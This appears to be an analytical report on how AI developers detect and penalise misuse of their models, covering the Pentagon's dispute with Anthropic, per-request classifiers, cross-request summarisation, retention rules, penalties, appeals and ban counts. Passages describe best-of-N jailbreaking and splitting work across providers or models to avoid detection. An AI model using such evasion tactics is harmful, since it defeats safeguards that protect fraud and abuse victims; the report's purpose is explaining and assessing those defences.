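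On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear the case. The evidence for this forecast is limited to three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed panel rulings that had favoured the executive.

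A permanent injunction blocks the Section 3252 designation, but the FASCSA designation remains in force. According to Mondaq, contractors don't have to remove Claude from their Pentagon work until a contracting officer tells them to in writing. Those who depend on it still risk having to replace it at short notice.

Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), a repost of another outlet's story, quotes Michael as saying on 20 November that the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities". He complained that Anthropic's terms forbid battlefield management and weapons development. The public usage policy does forbid both, but in the negotiations Anthropic had insisted on prohibiting only two uses. His complaint applies better to a weapons manufacturer that buys Claude on ordinary terms.

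### OpenAI's terms

OpenAI announced its own Pentagon agreement on 27 February, the same day Hegseth announced Anthropic's designation. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* lists three "red lines". The Pentagon may not use OpenAI's technology for mass domestic surveillance, for directing autonomous weapons, or for high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scoring. OpenAI claimed the agreement had more guardrails than any earlier agreement for classified work, including Anthropic's.

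The limits may not be as strict as that list suggests. According to Built In's *Is OpenAI’s Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?*, the contract allows "all lawful purposes", and the limit on autonomous weapons applies where law or policy requires human control. If so, OpenAI prohibited only what the military's existing rules already prohibited, whereas Anthropic wanted a ban that did not depend on those rules. That difference may explain why the Pentagon accepted OpenAI's red lines but punished Anthropic for similar ones. The Intercept (2026) pointed out that OpenAI offered the public no proof of what the contract achieves.

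OpenAI has since published principles for national security work and added them to its usage policy. The company says it will not support high-stakes decisions, including decisions to use force, "without appropriate human judgment and accountability". This would exclude a system that chose and attacked targets with nobody involved, but it might not exclude one in which an officer approved 50 targets in a few minutes, because OpenAI does not define "appropriate" in that commitment.

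OpenAI also criticised other developers for using usage policies as their main safeguard in national security work. The California record supports that criticism of Anthropic, since its limits on such work were contractual and it could not check compliance. OpenAI's claim to have done better is harder to assess without the contract and some evidence of how the safeguards work.

### Holding a powerful customer to a limit

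Anthropic can often see an ordinary API customer's traffic and can enforce its policies by suspending the account. With Claude Gov it could do neither, so it had no direct way to tell whether the Pentagon was respecting the two bans. It could refuse to sign a contract without the bans, and it did. The Pentagon then turned to other suppliers, as Hegseth had said it could, and used the government's powers to discourage others from buying from Anthropic. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Anthropic presented evidence in court that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. Either amount could exceed the value of the Pentagon agreement.

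Neither court said that Anthropic had to sell without restrictions, and Lin said the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier. The disagreement was over what else the government could do to a company that refused. The America First Policy Institute, which filed a brief for the government, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a vendor able to withhold critical technology or attach conditions to it can create an operational risk without intending sabotage. That risk is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from someone else, but a weaker reason to bar contractors from using Claude in work where a refusal would endanger nobody, which was part of Hegseth's original announcement. Anthropic argues that the D.C. Circuit's ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply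 Risk Ban*.

The ruling also gives developers that want government business a reason to put their limits in the contract and keep them out of the model, because the D.C. Circuit treated past refusals, and the way Anthropic trains its models, as evidence of risk. Limits that exist only in the contract depend on the customer's good faith. If Anthropic instead trained Claude to refuse to select human targets, the limit could hold even when Anthropic couldn't see the traffic.

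An independent check might avoid some of this problem. Claude Gov already records risk scores that Anthropic can't read. If the scores can pick out the two banned uses, an inspector with security clearance could review them afterward and report only breaches. Anthropic would not see military secrets, and nobody would need its permission during an operation. The Pentagon would still have to agree to the inspector, and it objected to the two limits themselves.

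## Finding violations in API traffic

Anthropic can usually score and store each request from an ordinary API customer and compare it with others, unlike requests from the Pentagon. It combines these automated checks with human review and outside tips.

### Checks on each request

The earliest check runs while the model is answering. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes classifiers that are Claude models fine-tuned or prompted for the task. Each checks for a particular kind of harm, and several can score the same conversation at once.

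If a classifier detects a likely attempt to produce spam or malware, Anthropic's software can add instructions to the system prompt that steer Claude's answer. In a narrow set of cases, it can stop Claude from answering. Steering may be harder for a customer to notice than a block, because the agent still gets a reply and continues, though an email it writes may be blander than the customer wanted.

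For accounts that show signs of misuse, Anthropic can also disable just the computer use tool, which lets Claude operate a computer through the screen, mouse and keyboard. It built this control because tests before launch showed that the tool could help people produce and spread spam.

The classifiers have to process trillions of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, without adding much computation or disrupting legitimate work. Judging a single request quickly works well when somebody asks for ransomware, but badly for a polite sales email that could come from a real shop or a fake one.

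Known images of child sexual abuse are easier to find. Anthropic compares a hash, or digital fingerprint, of each image uploaded to its own products with a database of known material. Between January and June 2026, Anthropic sent 15,079 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the US clearing house for such reports. Hash matching produced 12,614 of them, and a classifier for previously unknown material produced 2,018. Hash matching works only if somebody has already identified the image. Nobody has a comparable database of scam messages, and an agent can write a new message for every victim, so developers have to rely on classifiers for most of what agents do.

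### Patterns across many requests

Some violations don't show up in any single request. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping one gets through. Each variation may look like a clumsy question, and the attack is apparent only from the series. Anthropic also says that state-sponsored espionage and data extortion become visible only when its classifiers can analyze many requests together.

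To find such patterns, Anthropic keeps traffic for a time and analyses it. In one method, which Anthropic calls hierarchical summarisation, a model summarises each interaction, and then a model summarises the summaries. Suppose a customer's agent fakes clicks on advertisements. The summary of one interaction might read "opened a recipe site and clicked an advert", which looks harmless. A summary of 4,000 such summaries would show one account clicking adverts on the same 30 sites day and night. Anthropic uses the method to monitor computer use and possible cyber attacks.

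Summaries can also reveal harms that nobody listed in advance. A classifier is usually trained to detect a fixed set of harms, whereas Anthropic instructs its summarising system to flag plainly harmful use even if the use matches none of the descriptions it was given. However, summaries lose detail. A summary that mentions "a login page for a bank" may leave out that the web address was one letter away from the real bank's.

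Anthropic also compares activity with typical usage to find anomalies, such as a sudden spike in an account's traffic. This is probably less useful for agents than for people, because many legitimate agents run all night, while a person who sends messages at four in the morning for a month is unusual.

### Human review and false flags

Human review follows automated detection. In *Preventing and monitoring model misuse*, an older document, Anthropic says that rules and thresholds trigger reviews, and that staff audit the automated systems and decide edge cases. Anthropic now says that, for its most capable models, no employee can read stored conversations by default. If the automated systems flag one, a small group of approved reviewers can open it, and a log they cannot alter records each access.

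Violations are rare enough that even a good classifier can waste most of reviewers' limited time on false positives. The following example and its numbers are invented.

Suppose a developer has 1,000,000 accounts and 200 of them break a rule. A classifier flags 90% of the violators and 1% of the other accounts. That is 180 violators and 9,998 innocent accounts, so only 180 of the 10,178 flags are correct, or about 1 in 57.

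The developer then runs a slower automated check on the flagged accounts, perhaps by summarising a month of their traffic. This check keeps 90% of the true flags and 2% of the false ones, which leaves 162 violators and about 200 innocent accounts.

| | Violators flagged | Innocent accounts flagged | Share of flags that are right | Review time at 30 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the classifier | 180 | 9,998 | 1.8% | 5,089 hours |
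| After the slower check | 162 | about 200 | 45% | 181 hours |

If the developer repeated the scan every month with similar results, it would need about 30 full-time reviewers without the slower check and little more than one with it. However, the classifier missed 20 of the 200 violators and the slower check dropped another 18, so 38 never reach a reviewer. If the developer automatically banned all 362 accounts flagged by both checks, about 200 of them, more than half, would belong to customers who had done nothing wrong.

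Catching more violators would barely improve these figures. Even if the classifier caught all 200 violators, about 98% of its flags would still be wrong, because innocent accounts outnumber violators 4,999 to 1. Cutting the false-flag rate from 1% to 0.1% would help far more, since it would reduce wrongly flagged accounts from 9,998 to about 1,000.

Whether saving 4,908 hours justifies missing 18 more violators depends on the rule. It probably does for fake product reviews. If the 200 accounts were trying to make a biological weapon, a sensible developer would spend the extra hours.

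The example also assumes that the two checks make mostly different mistakes. But both might mistake a hospital's security team for an attacker, and the slower check would then keep far more than 2% of the false flags. The slower check helps most if it uses information the classifier didn't have, such as the customer's history or a document showing permission for the test.

### Leads from outside

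A developer can learn of some violations from sources outside its own traffic. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, investigations begin with its detection tools, enforcement team, intelligence partners and public sources. Anthropic watches social media, messaging platforms and hacker forums for people discussing misuse, and checks public code repositories against its own data. Investigators work out what the person was doing and, where the evidence allows, who it was, before Anthropic bans the accounts. Anthropic then uses their findings to update its classifiers and policy.

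OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes how, after a tip from WhatsApp, OpenAI banned a network of ChatGPT accounts that very likely originated in Cambodia and was probably operating in or around the border city of Poipet. The network's members posed as romantic partners, investment experts, gambling companies and police officers. They used ChatGPT to write and translate messages, which they sent to victims on services such as WhatsApp and Telegram.

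OpenAI and WhatsApp were well placed to see different parts of the fraud. People ordinarily ask ChatGPT to translate declarations of love, so such a request wouldn't by itself suggest fraud. WhatsApp, which carried messages to victims, could have received complaints from them or noticed one account sending similar messages to many strangers, although OpenAI doesn't say what the tip contained. OpenAI's investigation found that some of the accounts had also created forged passports and a fake cryptocurrency trading interface, and had kept records of employees' debts and disciplinary fines.

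The case suggests that tips matter for finding fraud, where the harm happens on somebody else's service. It doesn't prove that OpenAI's classifiers had missed the network, because a tip can start an investigation into accounts that software has already flagged. OpenAI estimated from the scammers' messages that they may have dealt with hundreds of victims, but it could not verify the losses.

These were ChatGPT users rather than API customers. Tracing a WhatsApp message to an API customer would be harder, because the customer's program could have edited or translated the message after the model wrote it. The model's developer would also need to have kept the original, and might have deleted it if nobody flagged it at the time and the tip came two months later.

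### What a developer can see of a customer's agent

The developer sees what passes between the customer's program and the model, but not the program itself.

| Part of the agent | What the developer can see | What it cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | The system prompt and conversation history in each call | Instructions to other companies' models |
| Tools | Each tool's name and description, and the model's requests to use it | The code behind the tool |
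| Results | Whatever the customer's program sends back | Whether it is true, or what happened afterwards |
| Time and money | When each call arrived and how much model use the customer paid for | What the agent spends elsewhere, such as on advertising |
| People | Anything a person writes that enters the conversation | Approvals in the customer's own software |

If the agent sold one share, the developer would see a request to place an order and a result saying that the share had been sold. The developer would see the same text if the customer were testing the agent with pretend money.

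A customer can also divide a job between models. The customer could ask one model for a list of small law firms and use another, running on their own computer, to write a fraudulent invoice for each. The first model's developer would see only a request for business contacts.

Violations can be hard to trace even when the customer is honest. The hotel software firm may send questions from 300 hotels through one account, so if a receptionist at one of them misuses Claude, Anthropic may not be able to tell who did it. Anthropic invites such customers to send an identifier for each end user, scrambled to protect the person's privacy, so that it can trace a violation to one person. Sending identifiers is optional, but a firm that doesn't send them runs a greater risk of losing its whole account over one user.

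Developers could learn some things from a customer's code that they can't learn from traffic. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, a paper published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, proposes scoring an agent's autonomy by inspecting the code that runs it, without running the agent. An inspector could check, for example, whether the code requires a person to approve orders above $1,000. But customers would have to hand over their code, and they could change it the next day.

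### Anthropic's study of agents on its API

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) shows how much a developer can learn from traffic alone. Researchers randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls from the public API. Claude read each one with its system prompt and conversation history, then scored it from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy. A risk score of 1 meant that a mistake would have no consequences, and a high autonomy score meant that the agent seemed to be acting independently instead of following explicit instructions. The researchers grouped similar actions and averaged the scores for each group.

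Most of the actions were low-risk, and software engineering made up nearly half of them. About 80% of the calls came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. Claude classified only 0.8% of actions as irreversible; sending an email to a customer is one example.

Some form of human involvement was less common in harder work, appearing in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks and 67% of calls on highly complex ones. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. The real figures could be lower, because a manual check of Claude's ratings found that it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. They could also be higher, because a customer may have staff check the agent's work later, where Anthropic can't see it.

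The study could not group separate API calls into sessions (complete runs of one agent), which Anthropic says it has "no reliable way" to do. A long conversation includes its earlier steps, but Anthropic cannot connect the calls if the customer restarts the agent from saved notes or splits the job among several agents. Anthropic knows which account sent each call, so it can still summarise an account's activity, but the summary would be rather muddled for an account that runs 50 agents for different purposes.

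Anthropic could measure how long agents worked only in Claude Code, its own coding agent, because it can link the requests there. Half of Claude's turns, the stretches of work before it stopped, lasted about 45 seconds or less. The length of the longest 0.1% nearly doubled between October 2025 and January 2026, from under 25 minutes to over 45, before falling somewhat. Experienced users let Claude Code run without approving each action in over 40% of sessions, compared with roughly 20% for new users, but they also interrupted it more often. Anthropic takes this as a sign that they had moved from approving steps to watching for trouble. The same may not be true of API customers' agents, which might have no user watching them.

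The study's limits matter for enforcement. One group of actions with a risk score of 6.0, among the highest, involved hidden code for stealing API keys, disguised as a normal software feature. Anthropic thinks many such cases were security tests, but it can't distinguish these from real attacks by looking at a single call. A group of agents trading cryptocurrency for profit scored 7.7 for autonomy and 2.2 for risk, and Anthropic could not tell whether any of the trades had gone through.

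Rare misuse could also be missing from the results, because the researchers protected privacy by leaving out any group of actions that too few customers performed. Their sample also gave more weight to agents that make many calls, so an agent that edits files all day counts for more than one that commits a fraud in five steps. Anthropic didn't design the study to find violators, and these choices make sense for a survey of ordinary use, but they mean the study can't show how much misuse there is.

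### How long the evidence lasts

Past traffic can be scanned only while someone still stores it. According to a June 2026 copy of Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?*, the company deletes API customers' inputs and outputs within 30 days. According to a December copy of its *API and data retention*, it does not keep conversation content by default, except for Covered Models. The rule may have changed in between, or the December wording may concern only what the API's features need to store, since that page refers readers elsewhere for the standard retention policy. Customers can ask Anthropic which rule applies to them.

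Anthropic requires traffic from its Covered Models to be kept for at least 30 days on every platform that offers them. Anthropic's *Covered Models* describes these as models whose abilities create a higher risk if someone misuses them. By November 2026, the list consisted of versions 5, 5.1 and 5.2 of both Claude Fable and Claude Mythos.

If Anthropic's classifiers flag a conversation as a violation, the company can keep the text for up to two years and the classifier scores for up to seven. It can therefore see that an account has been flagged repeatedly over five years, even though it no longer has the text of the earliest conversations. OpenAI keeps its API abuse-monitoring logs, which may contain prompts, responses and classifier results, for up to 30 days by default. It can keep them longer if the law requires it or if it reasonably needs them to protect its services or other people.

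Some customers, such as banks and law firms, don't want a supplier to hold their text. Under zero data retention, the developer does not store a customer's inputs and outputs after answering. Both companies require approval for it. Anthropic still runs its real-time classifiers on this traffic and keeps the results. It may also keep flagged text for up to two years.

Zero data retention thus leaves a record mainly of what the classifiers flagged at the time. A best-of-N attacker could send 500 variations, and if the classifiers flagged none of them, no text would be stored for a later scan. Some features aren't covered because they need storage. Claude Managed Agents, in which Anthropic runs the agent's loop, keeps a transcript until the customer deletes it, though customers who host the sessions themselves can be exempt. Customers who let Anthropic run the loop therefore leave a fuller record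 than those who write their own.

### Who monitors on Amazon, Google and Microsoft

The answer depends on both the cloud company and the product. Anthropic names the data processor, the company that handles data on the customer's behalf, for each way of buying Claude.

| How the customer buys Claude | Data processor |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's own API | Anthropic |
| Claude Platform on AWS | Anthropic |
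| Amazon Bedrock | Amazon |
| Google Cloud, Anthropic-managed version | Anthropic |
| Google Cloud, Google-managed version | Google |
| Microsoft Foundry | Anthropic |

The data processor usually holds the text of a flagged conversation, though it may not be the one that reads it. On Bedrock and Google's Agent Platform, even the 30-day record for Covered Models stays in the cloud provider's environment. When a customer buys Claude through Microsoft, however, Anthropic is still the processor.

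Splitting the traffic this way could help an offender. Someone who does half the work through Bedrock and half through Anthropic's own API leaves part of the evidence with each company, and neither may have enough to see a pattern. Banning the person from one service also wouldn't automatically alert the other. The WhatsApp case shows that companies can share leads, but someone has to notice the suspicious activity first.

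### Monitoring traffic without holding it

In August and September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced a way to look for patterns over time without storing customers' text on their own systems. Both had concluded that checking each request separately was not enough. OpenAI acknowledged in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) that its existing safety systems for customers with zero data retention judged each interaction individually, although some serious risks might appear only across several.

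Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported that OpenAI's proposed system, Private Safety Processing, would look for misuse across related interactions and send OpenAI a narrowly defined safety signal. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* noted that the technical details were not public and that OpenAI planned to release a white paper when the rollout started in September. OpenAI still keeps images that its systems flag as possible child sexual abuse material, even for customers with zero data retention.

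Under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which Anthropic designed with more than 100 customers, customers can keep their activity data in their own cloud storage under their own encryption keys. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that automated systems scan a rolling window of this traffic for signs of serious misuse, including stolen credentials and attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons. The customer receives any flags, and no Anthropic employee has to review them. The company planned a phased rollout from autumn 2026. Until then, it is letting some eligible customers use Fable models with zero data retention for their own internal applications, and it can withdraw that permission in response to misuse.

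This arrangement shifts the work of reviewing alerts to the customer, along with the data. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* describes the alert queue as "yours to staff". A bank's security team may be better than Anthropic at clearing false flags, because it can ask the employee what he was doing. It may also spot a stolen API key sooner, because it knows which of the bank's systems should be using that key.

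The arrangement works less well when the customer itself is the violator. If a company's managers have told an agent to break into a competitor's network, a flag sent to that company warns the people who gave the order. Anthropic's real-time classifiers could still catch some of the requests. But the announcement doesn't commit customers to reporting what they find, or explain what Anthropic would do if a customer ignored a flag. The risk is probably small for the large firms that helped with the design, because they have auditors and regulators. It would grow if Anthropic offered the same terms to customers it knew less about.

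## Reviewing accounts, imposing penalties and hearing appeals

Once a reviewer agrees that a flagged account has broken the rules, the developer has to choose a penalty. This is fairly easy when the account belongs to one person writing scam messages. It is harder when the account belongs to a business, because the penalty also affects the business's users, most of whom have probably done nothing wrong.

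### Penalties for a business with its own users

Suppose somebody at one of the booking software firm's 300 hotels is using the software to write phishing emails. Anthropic has several possible responses.

| Penalty | Effect on the firm | When it makes sense |
|---|---|---|
| Warn | It gets an email, and everything keeps working | The firm is probably honest and can find the culprit |
| Throttle | Requests slow down for all 300 hotels | The harm depends on volume, as with spam, and reviewers need time |
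| Limit | It loses one feature, or has to shut out one user | The abuse depends on that feature or comes from that user |
| Suspend | All 300 hotels lose the AI features until Anthropic restores access | The harm is serious and continuing, or the firm ignored a warning |
| Terminate | It has to find another supplier | The firm itself is the violator |
| Ban the whole organisation | Every account its staff hold stops working | Several of its accounts are working together |
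| Report to the authorities | Police or another body may investigate | Somebody is in danger, or the law requires a report |

A warning harms the 299 innocent hotels less than any other penalty would. It is a poor choice if the firm is taking part in the fraud, because it gives the firm time to open another account.

Anthropic bases its warnings to API customers on thresholds of violating behaviour across the whole account. It doesn't say whether a threshold is a number of violations or a share of traffic, which matters to large customers. If the threshold were 50 flagged requests a month, a firm with 300 hotels would reach it long before a firm with three, even if their users behaved equally well. If it were one request in 1,000, a person could write 500 phishing emails among a million ordinary booking questions without the account reaching it.

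OpenAI can ask a customer to shut out an end user who violates its policies. This is usually the fairest penalty if the customer can tell who the user is, but OpenAI doesn't have to try it first. One user's violation can also put the customer in breach and allow OpenAI to suspend access for everyone. OpenAI promises to try to keep a suspension narrow, but only when it is responding to a security emergency.

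### Notice and the end of the contract

Customers have more right to an explanation when a penalty takes effect slowly. Anthropic must describe a breach before it can terminate a contract for it. When it suspends access, it doesn't promise to send notice beforehand or to identify the rule in that notice. OpenAI promises to make reasonable efforts to notify customers before suspending them, except when it reasonably needs to act without warning.

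Anthropic gives customers 30 days to fix a breach, but it can also end the contract for convenience, meaning without any reason, on 30 days' notice. A customer that fixes a breach in the first week could therefore lose access on the same day as one that does nothing. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement has no general right to terminate for convenience. OpenAI can terminate if the customer leaves a material breach unfixed for 30 days, goes out of business or becomes insolvent.

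Termination by OpenAI can be more expensive, though. If the customer has committed to a minimum spend, the unpaid remainder falls due at once. A firm that had committed $500,000 and paid $100,000 would owe another $400,000 for a service it could no longer use.

Anthropic can also suspend a customer that has broken no rules if serving it would materially increase the cost of providing the service. The clause is next to one about legal prohibitions, so Anthropic may have written it with new regulations or taxes in mind. Heavy use alone shouldn't normally trigger it, since API customers pay for what they use.

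### Reporting a customer to the authorities

Anthropic's commercial terms make an API customer's inputs and outputs confidential. Anthropic may disclose them if a law or court order requires it, and must then promptly tell the customer unless the law forbids that. Reports of child sexual abuse material fit this exception because US law requires online services to report the material when they learn of it.

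Fraud is less straightforward because companies generally have no legal duty to report a customer's scam. Anthropic's commercial terms do not expressly permit it to volunteer a customer's text to the police, although other documents in the contract may. OpenAI gave itself permission to share information about abusive content after suspending or terminating a customer, if sharing it is reasonably necessary to protect its services or anyone else. If a customer's agent had been emailing fake invoices to law firms, OpenAI could tell the police which firms to warn.

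### How appeals work

A banned Anthropic user can appeal by logging in at claude.ai and filling in a form, and the Safeguards team can then review the case. If Anthropic has put an organisation on hold for unusual activity, a member whose own account is in good standing can press a button to request a review. Users dispute warnings by email. Anthropic gives no deadline for an answer and apologises on its help page for slower replies than usual. It does not promise that a different person will make the second decision.

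All banned users can still log in to export their data, though Anthropic may restrict what they can export depending on the violation. API customers usually have less data to lose, because their own programs store the prompts and conversation history. They mainly lose access to the service, which their users will notice within minutes.

OpenAI also lets users appeal suspensions, according to ConductAtlas' *OpenAI · Usage Policies*. For severe or repeated violations of its AI policy, Google may suspend a user's whole Google Account, so they could lose access to their email as well as the model.

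The case of Belo, an Argentine finance app, shows how an appeal can go for a business. All 60 of its employees lost access to Claude at once when Anthropic cut the company off on 18 April 2026. NDTV's *Anthropic's Claude Shut Down Firm Without Explanation, Claims CTO And Issues Warning* quotes the notice, in which Anthropic wrote that its automated systems had detected "a high volume of signals" of violations and that its team had reviewed them to validate the findings.

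Pato Molina, Belo's chief technology officer, complained on X. Mint's *Fintech CTO slams Anthropic over mass Claude suspensions* reports that Anthropic restored the accounts more than 15 hours after his post and apologised. Molina called the suspensions a false positive. According to Anthropic, then, the human check had taken place, but it failed to catch the mistake. Anthropic hasn't said what the signals were, but a reviewer who sees only the evidence behind a flag will tend to agree with it.

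Molina believed that the publicity got his accounts back. Anthropic's email mentioned only the appeal, and the timing fits either explanation. A firm without a viral post may wait longer. *报告称 Claude 半年封杀 1140 万个账号，申诉后仅 4.2 万翻案* (2026), an article republished by the Chinese technology site ITHome, collects complaints from developers who say that Anthropic refused their appeals with template emails. One of them lost a paid account on 3 October and learned only that he had violated the usage policy. The article doesn't include Anthropic's side. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in China, so some of the complainants may have broken the rule on supported regions even if their work was innocent.

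Suspensions can also result from software faults rather than a judgment about the customer. *OpenAI Admits Bug Behind Incorrect Account Suspensions and Begins Restoring Affected Users*, an article on a little-known site, reports that a bug at OpenAI suspended accounts by mistake. Some users on OpenAI's forum said that the API integrations in their customer-facing products had stopped working. The article is weak evidence and does not give the number of accounts affected.

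### Anthropic's ban counts

Anthropic has published the number of accounts it bans every half-year since the second half of 2024. OpenAI and Google do not appear to publish a comparable count. The last three columns below are calculated from Anthropic's rounded figures.

| Period | Bans | Appeals | Overturned | Appeals per 100 bans | Appeals that succeeded | Bans overturned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
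| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3 | 4.2% | 0.14% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1 | 2.9% | 0.14% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6 | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5 | 10.6% | 0.37% |

The number of bans rose almost eightfold between late 2025 and early 2026, and Anthropic hasn't explained why. A change in what it counts can't easily explain the rise, because Anthropic used the same wording for both periods. Such a change might help to explain the smaller rise before that, from 690,000 in early 2025 to 1.45 million in late 2025. Anthropic mentioned only violations of its usage policy when it reported the figures for 2024 and early 2025, but for late 2025 it added breaches of its terms of service and of its rules on supported regions.

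Growth probably accounts for some of the rise in bans. Anthropic's revenue also rose roughly eightfold, from $1.382 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $11.555 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026), so bans may simply have grown with the business. The comparison is rough, since much of the new revenue could come from existing customers using Claude more, which would add no accounts.

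Repeat offenders could also inflate the total. Vedomosti's *Покупатели серого доступа к Claude принесли Anthropic до $2,3 млрд* (2026) describes a market of middlemen who constantly look for replacements for blocked accounts. A middleman who loses an account every week would add 26 bans to a half-year's count. Anthropic counts accounts rather than people, so outsiders cannot tell how many violators the 11.4 million represent.

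Anthropic also doesn't separate API customers from people who chat with Claude in its ban counts, give the reasons for the bans, or say whether an organisation like Belo is counted as one ban or as 60. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers some enforcement in more detail because European law requires it, but only for certain features of Claude.ai, not the API.

Without those breakdowns, the totals can't show how often Anthropic bans API customers. A business that spends $2 million a year on Claude and an account opened to send spam would each add one to the total.

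### How many of the bans were mistakes

A low success rate for appeals doesn't by itself show whether Anthropic rarely bans the wrong person or rarely admits to having done so. ITHome takes the second view in its article and treats the 2026 figures as proof that appeals are almost pointless, but a fair system would also reject most appeals if most bans were correct.

If every overturned ban was a mistake, Anthropic wrongly banned at least 42,000 accounts in the first half of 2026, or 0.37% of all the accounts it banned. The real number is probably higher, since some innocent users don't appeal. It is almost certainly below 1.2 million, which is roughly what it would be if unappealed bans were wrong as often as appealed ones. Somebody who opened 500 accounts to send spam has much less reason to appeal than a company that needs Claude for its work.

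More worryingly, the share of appeals that succeeded rose from about 3% in late 2025 to about 11% in early 2026, although the proportion of banned users who appealed hardly changed. Overturned bans rose about 25-fold, while bans rose eightfold. This could mean that Anthropic caught more innocent accounts as it banned more people, or that reviewers became more willing to admit mistakes. The count of appeals may include repeated attempts by the same person, which would make the success rate per person higher than the table shows.

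Whichever explanation is right, software must have made most of the decisions. Anthropic banned about 63,000 accounts a day in the first half of 2026. Spending five minutes on each would have taken 5,250 hours a day and more than 650 people. Many bans probably don't need five minutes. ITHome's article mentions an account that Anthropic closed 15 minutes after its owner signed up, before he had sent a message, so the ban can't have been based on what he wrote. A business account with dozens of users deserves more care, and Anthropic says that Belo's account received it.

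### What violators pay

In November 2026, Anthropic disclosed that customers it had identified as violating its usage policies or commercial terms produced an estimated 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of the year, EconoTimes reports. Anthropic included the estimate in an amended filing for its planned sale of shares to the public, and warned that stricter enforcement might affect its growth. It didn't estimate how much revenue it might lose.

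Vedomosti estimates that Anthropic may have earned between $1.66 billion and $2.33 billion from customers who broke its access rules. Sostav's *Anthropic могла заработать до $2,3 млрд на нарушителях правил доступа к Claude* (2026) reports that the violations include unauthorised resale and use from unsupported countries, so many of these customers may have used Claude for ordinary programming rather than scams. The estimate leaves out violators whom Anthropic hadn't identified.

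Anthropic says in the filing that it needs time to detect violations, investigate and act, and that payments count as revenue until it restricts the customer's access. An API customer who violates the policy therefore keeps paying during the investigation, which gives a model developer a financial reason to be slow. There is no evidence that Anthropic delays on purpose. According to Sostav, Anthropic tightened its checks in August and September 2026, and owners of Russian accounts reported mass blocks in October.

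Anthropic has also given up revenue before. In *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025), it extended its ban to subsidiaries elsewhere through which companies from unsupported countries had been buying Claude. The rule covers any company more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies in unsupported regions such as China, so a subsidiary in Singapore could lose access without having misused Claude. CNA's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* cites an Anthropic executive who put the effect on revenue in the "low hundreds of millions of dollars".

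### API customers whose cases became public

Developers rarely name the businesses they cut off. OpenAI's agreement forbids either side from making public statements about their relationship without written permission, which may be one reason. The known cases mostly involve products that anyone could see.

The first, Dean.Bot, imitated Dean Phillips, a congressman who was challenging Joe Biden for the Democratic presidential nomination. The startup Delphi had built it on OpenAI's technology for a political committee that supported Phillips. Voters could talk to it on a website, and it told them that it was an AI. After The Washington Post reported on the bot in January 2024, OpenAI suspended Delphi's account, citing its bans on political campaigning and on impersonating people without their consent. Delphi took the bot down within days of its launch.

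In January 2025, videos spread online of a motorised rifle mount that aimed and fired on spoken commands. An engineer known as STS 3D had connected it to OpenAI's Realtime API, which lets programs hold live conversations with a model. OpenAI told reporters that it had found the violation and told the developer to stop before they asked about it. It cited its rules against using its services to develop or use weapons and against automating systems that can affect personal safety. OpenAI didn't say how it had found him, so it is unclear whether it detected the violation in API traffic or learned of it from the internet.

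OpenAI suspended the toy maker FoloToy's access in November 2025, within days of a report by the US consumer group PIRG on FoloToy's AI teddy bear, Kumma. In PIRG's tests, the bear told testers where to find knives and how to light matches, and talked about sex. OpenAI cited its rules against endangering or sexualising children. FoloToy withdrew its products for a safety review and was selling them again before the end of the month.

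Blame is harder to assign in the toy case than in the other two. Delphi and the engineer set out to build what OpenAI forbade, whereas FoloToy presumably never wanted its bear to discuss knives, and the words came from OpenAI's model. Under OpenAI's agreement, the fault was FoloToy's, because the customer is solely responsible for checking whether the model's output suits its product. That seems reasonable, because only FoloToy knew that the listener would be a small child and could have tested the bear before selling it. But OpenAI could have known that it was supplying a talking toy if the system prompt mentioned it.

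Outsiders drew attention to all three products, and access ended quickly afterward. These cases are weak evidence of how fast OpenAI finds violations in private traffic. A fraud agent has no public website for reporters to find, so the model's developer may have to detect it with classifiers alone.

### Agent tools running on flat-rate subscriptions

In 2026, Anthropic and Google also acted against people who ran third-party agent software on consumer subscriptions. The best-known tool was OpenClaw, an open-source scaffold for agents that run persistently. OpenClaw is free but needs a model. Using Claude through the API costs more the longer the agent works, while Claude's Pro and Max subscriptions have a fixed monthly price. Subscribers connected OpenClaw to their Claude accounts so the agent's work counted against the subscription.

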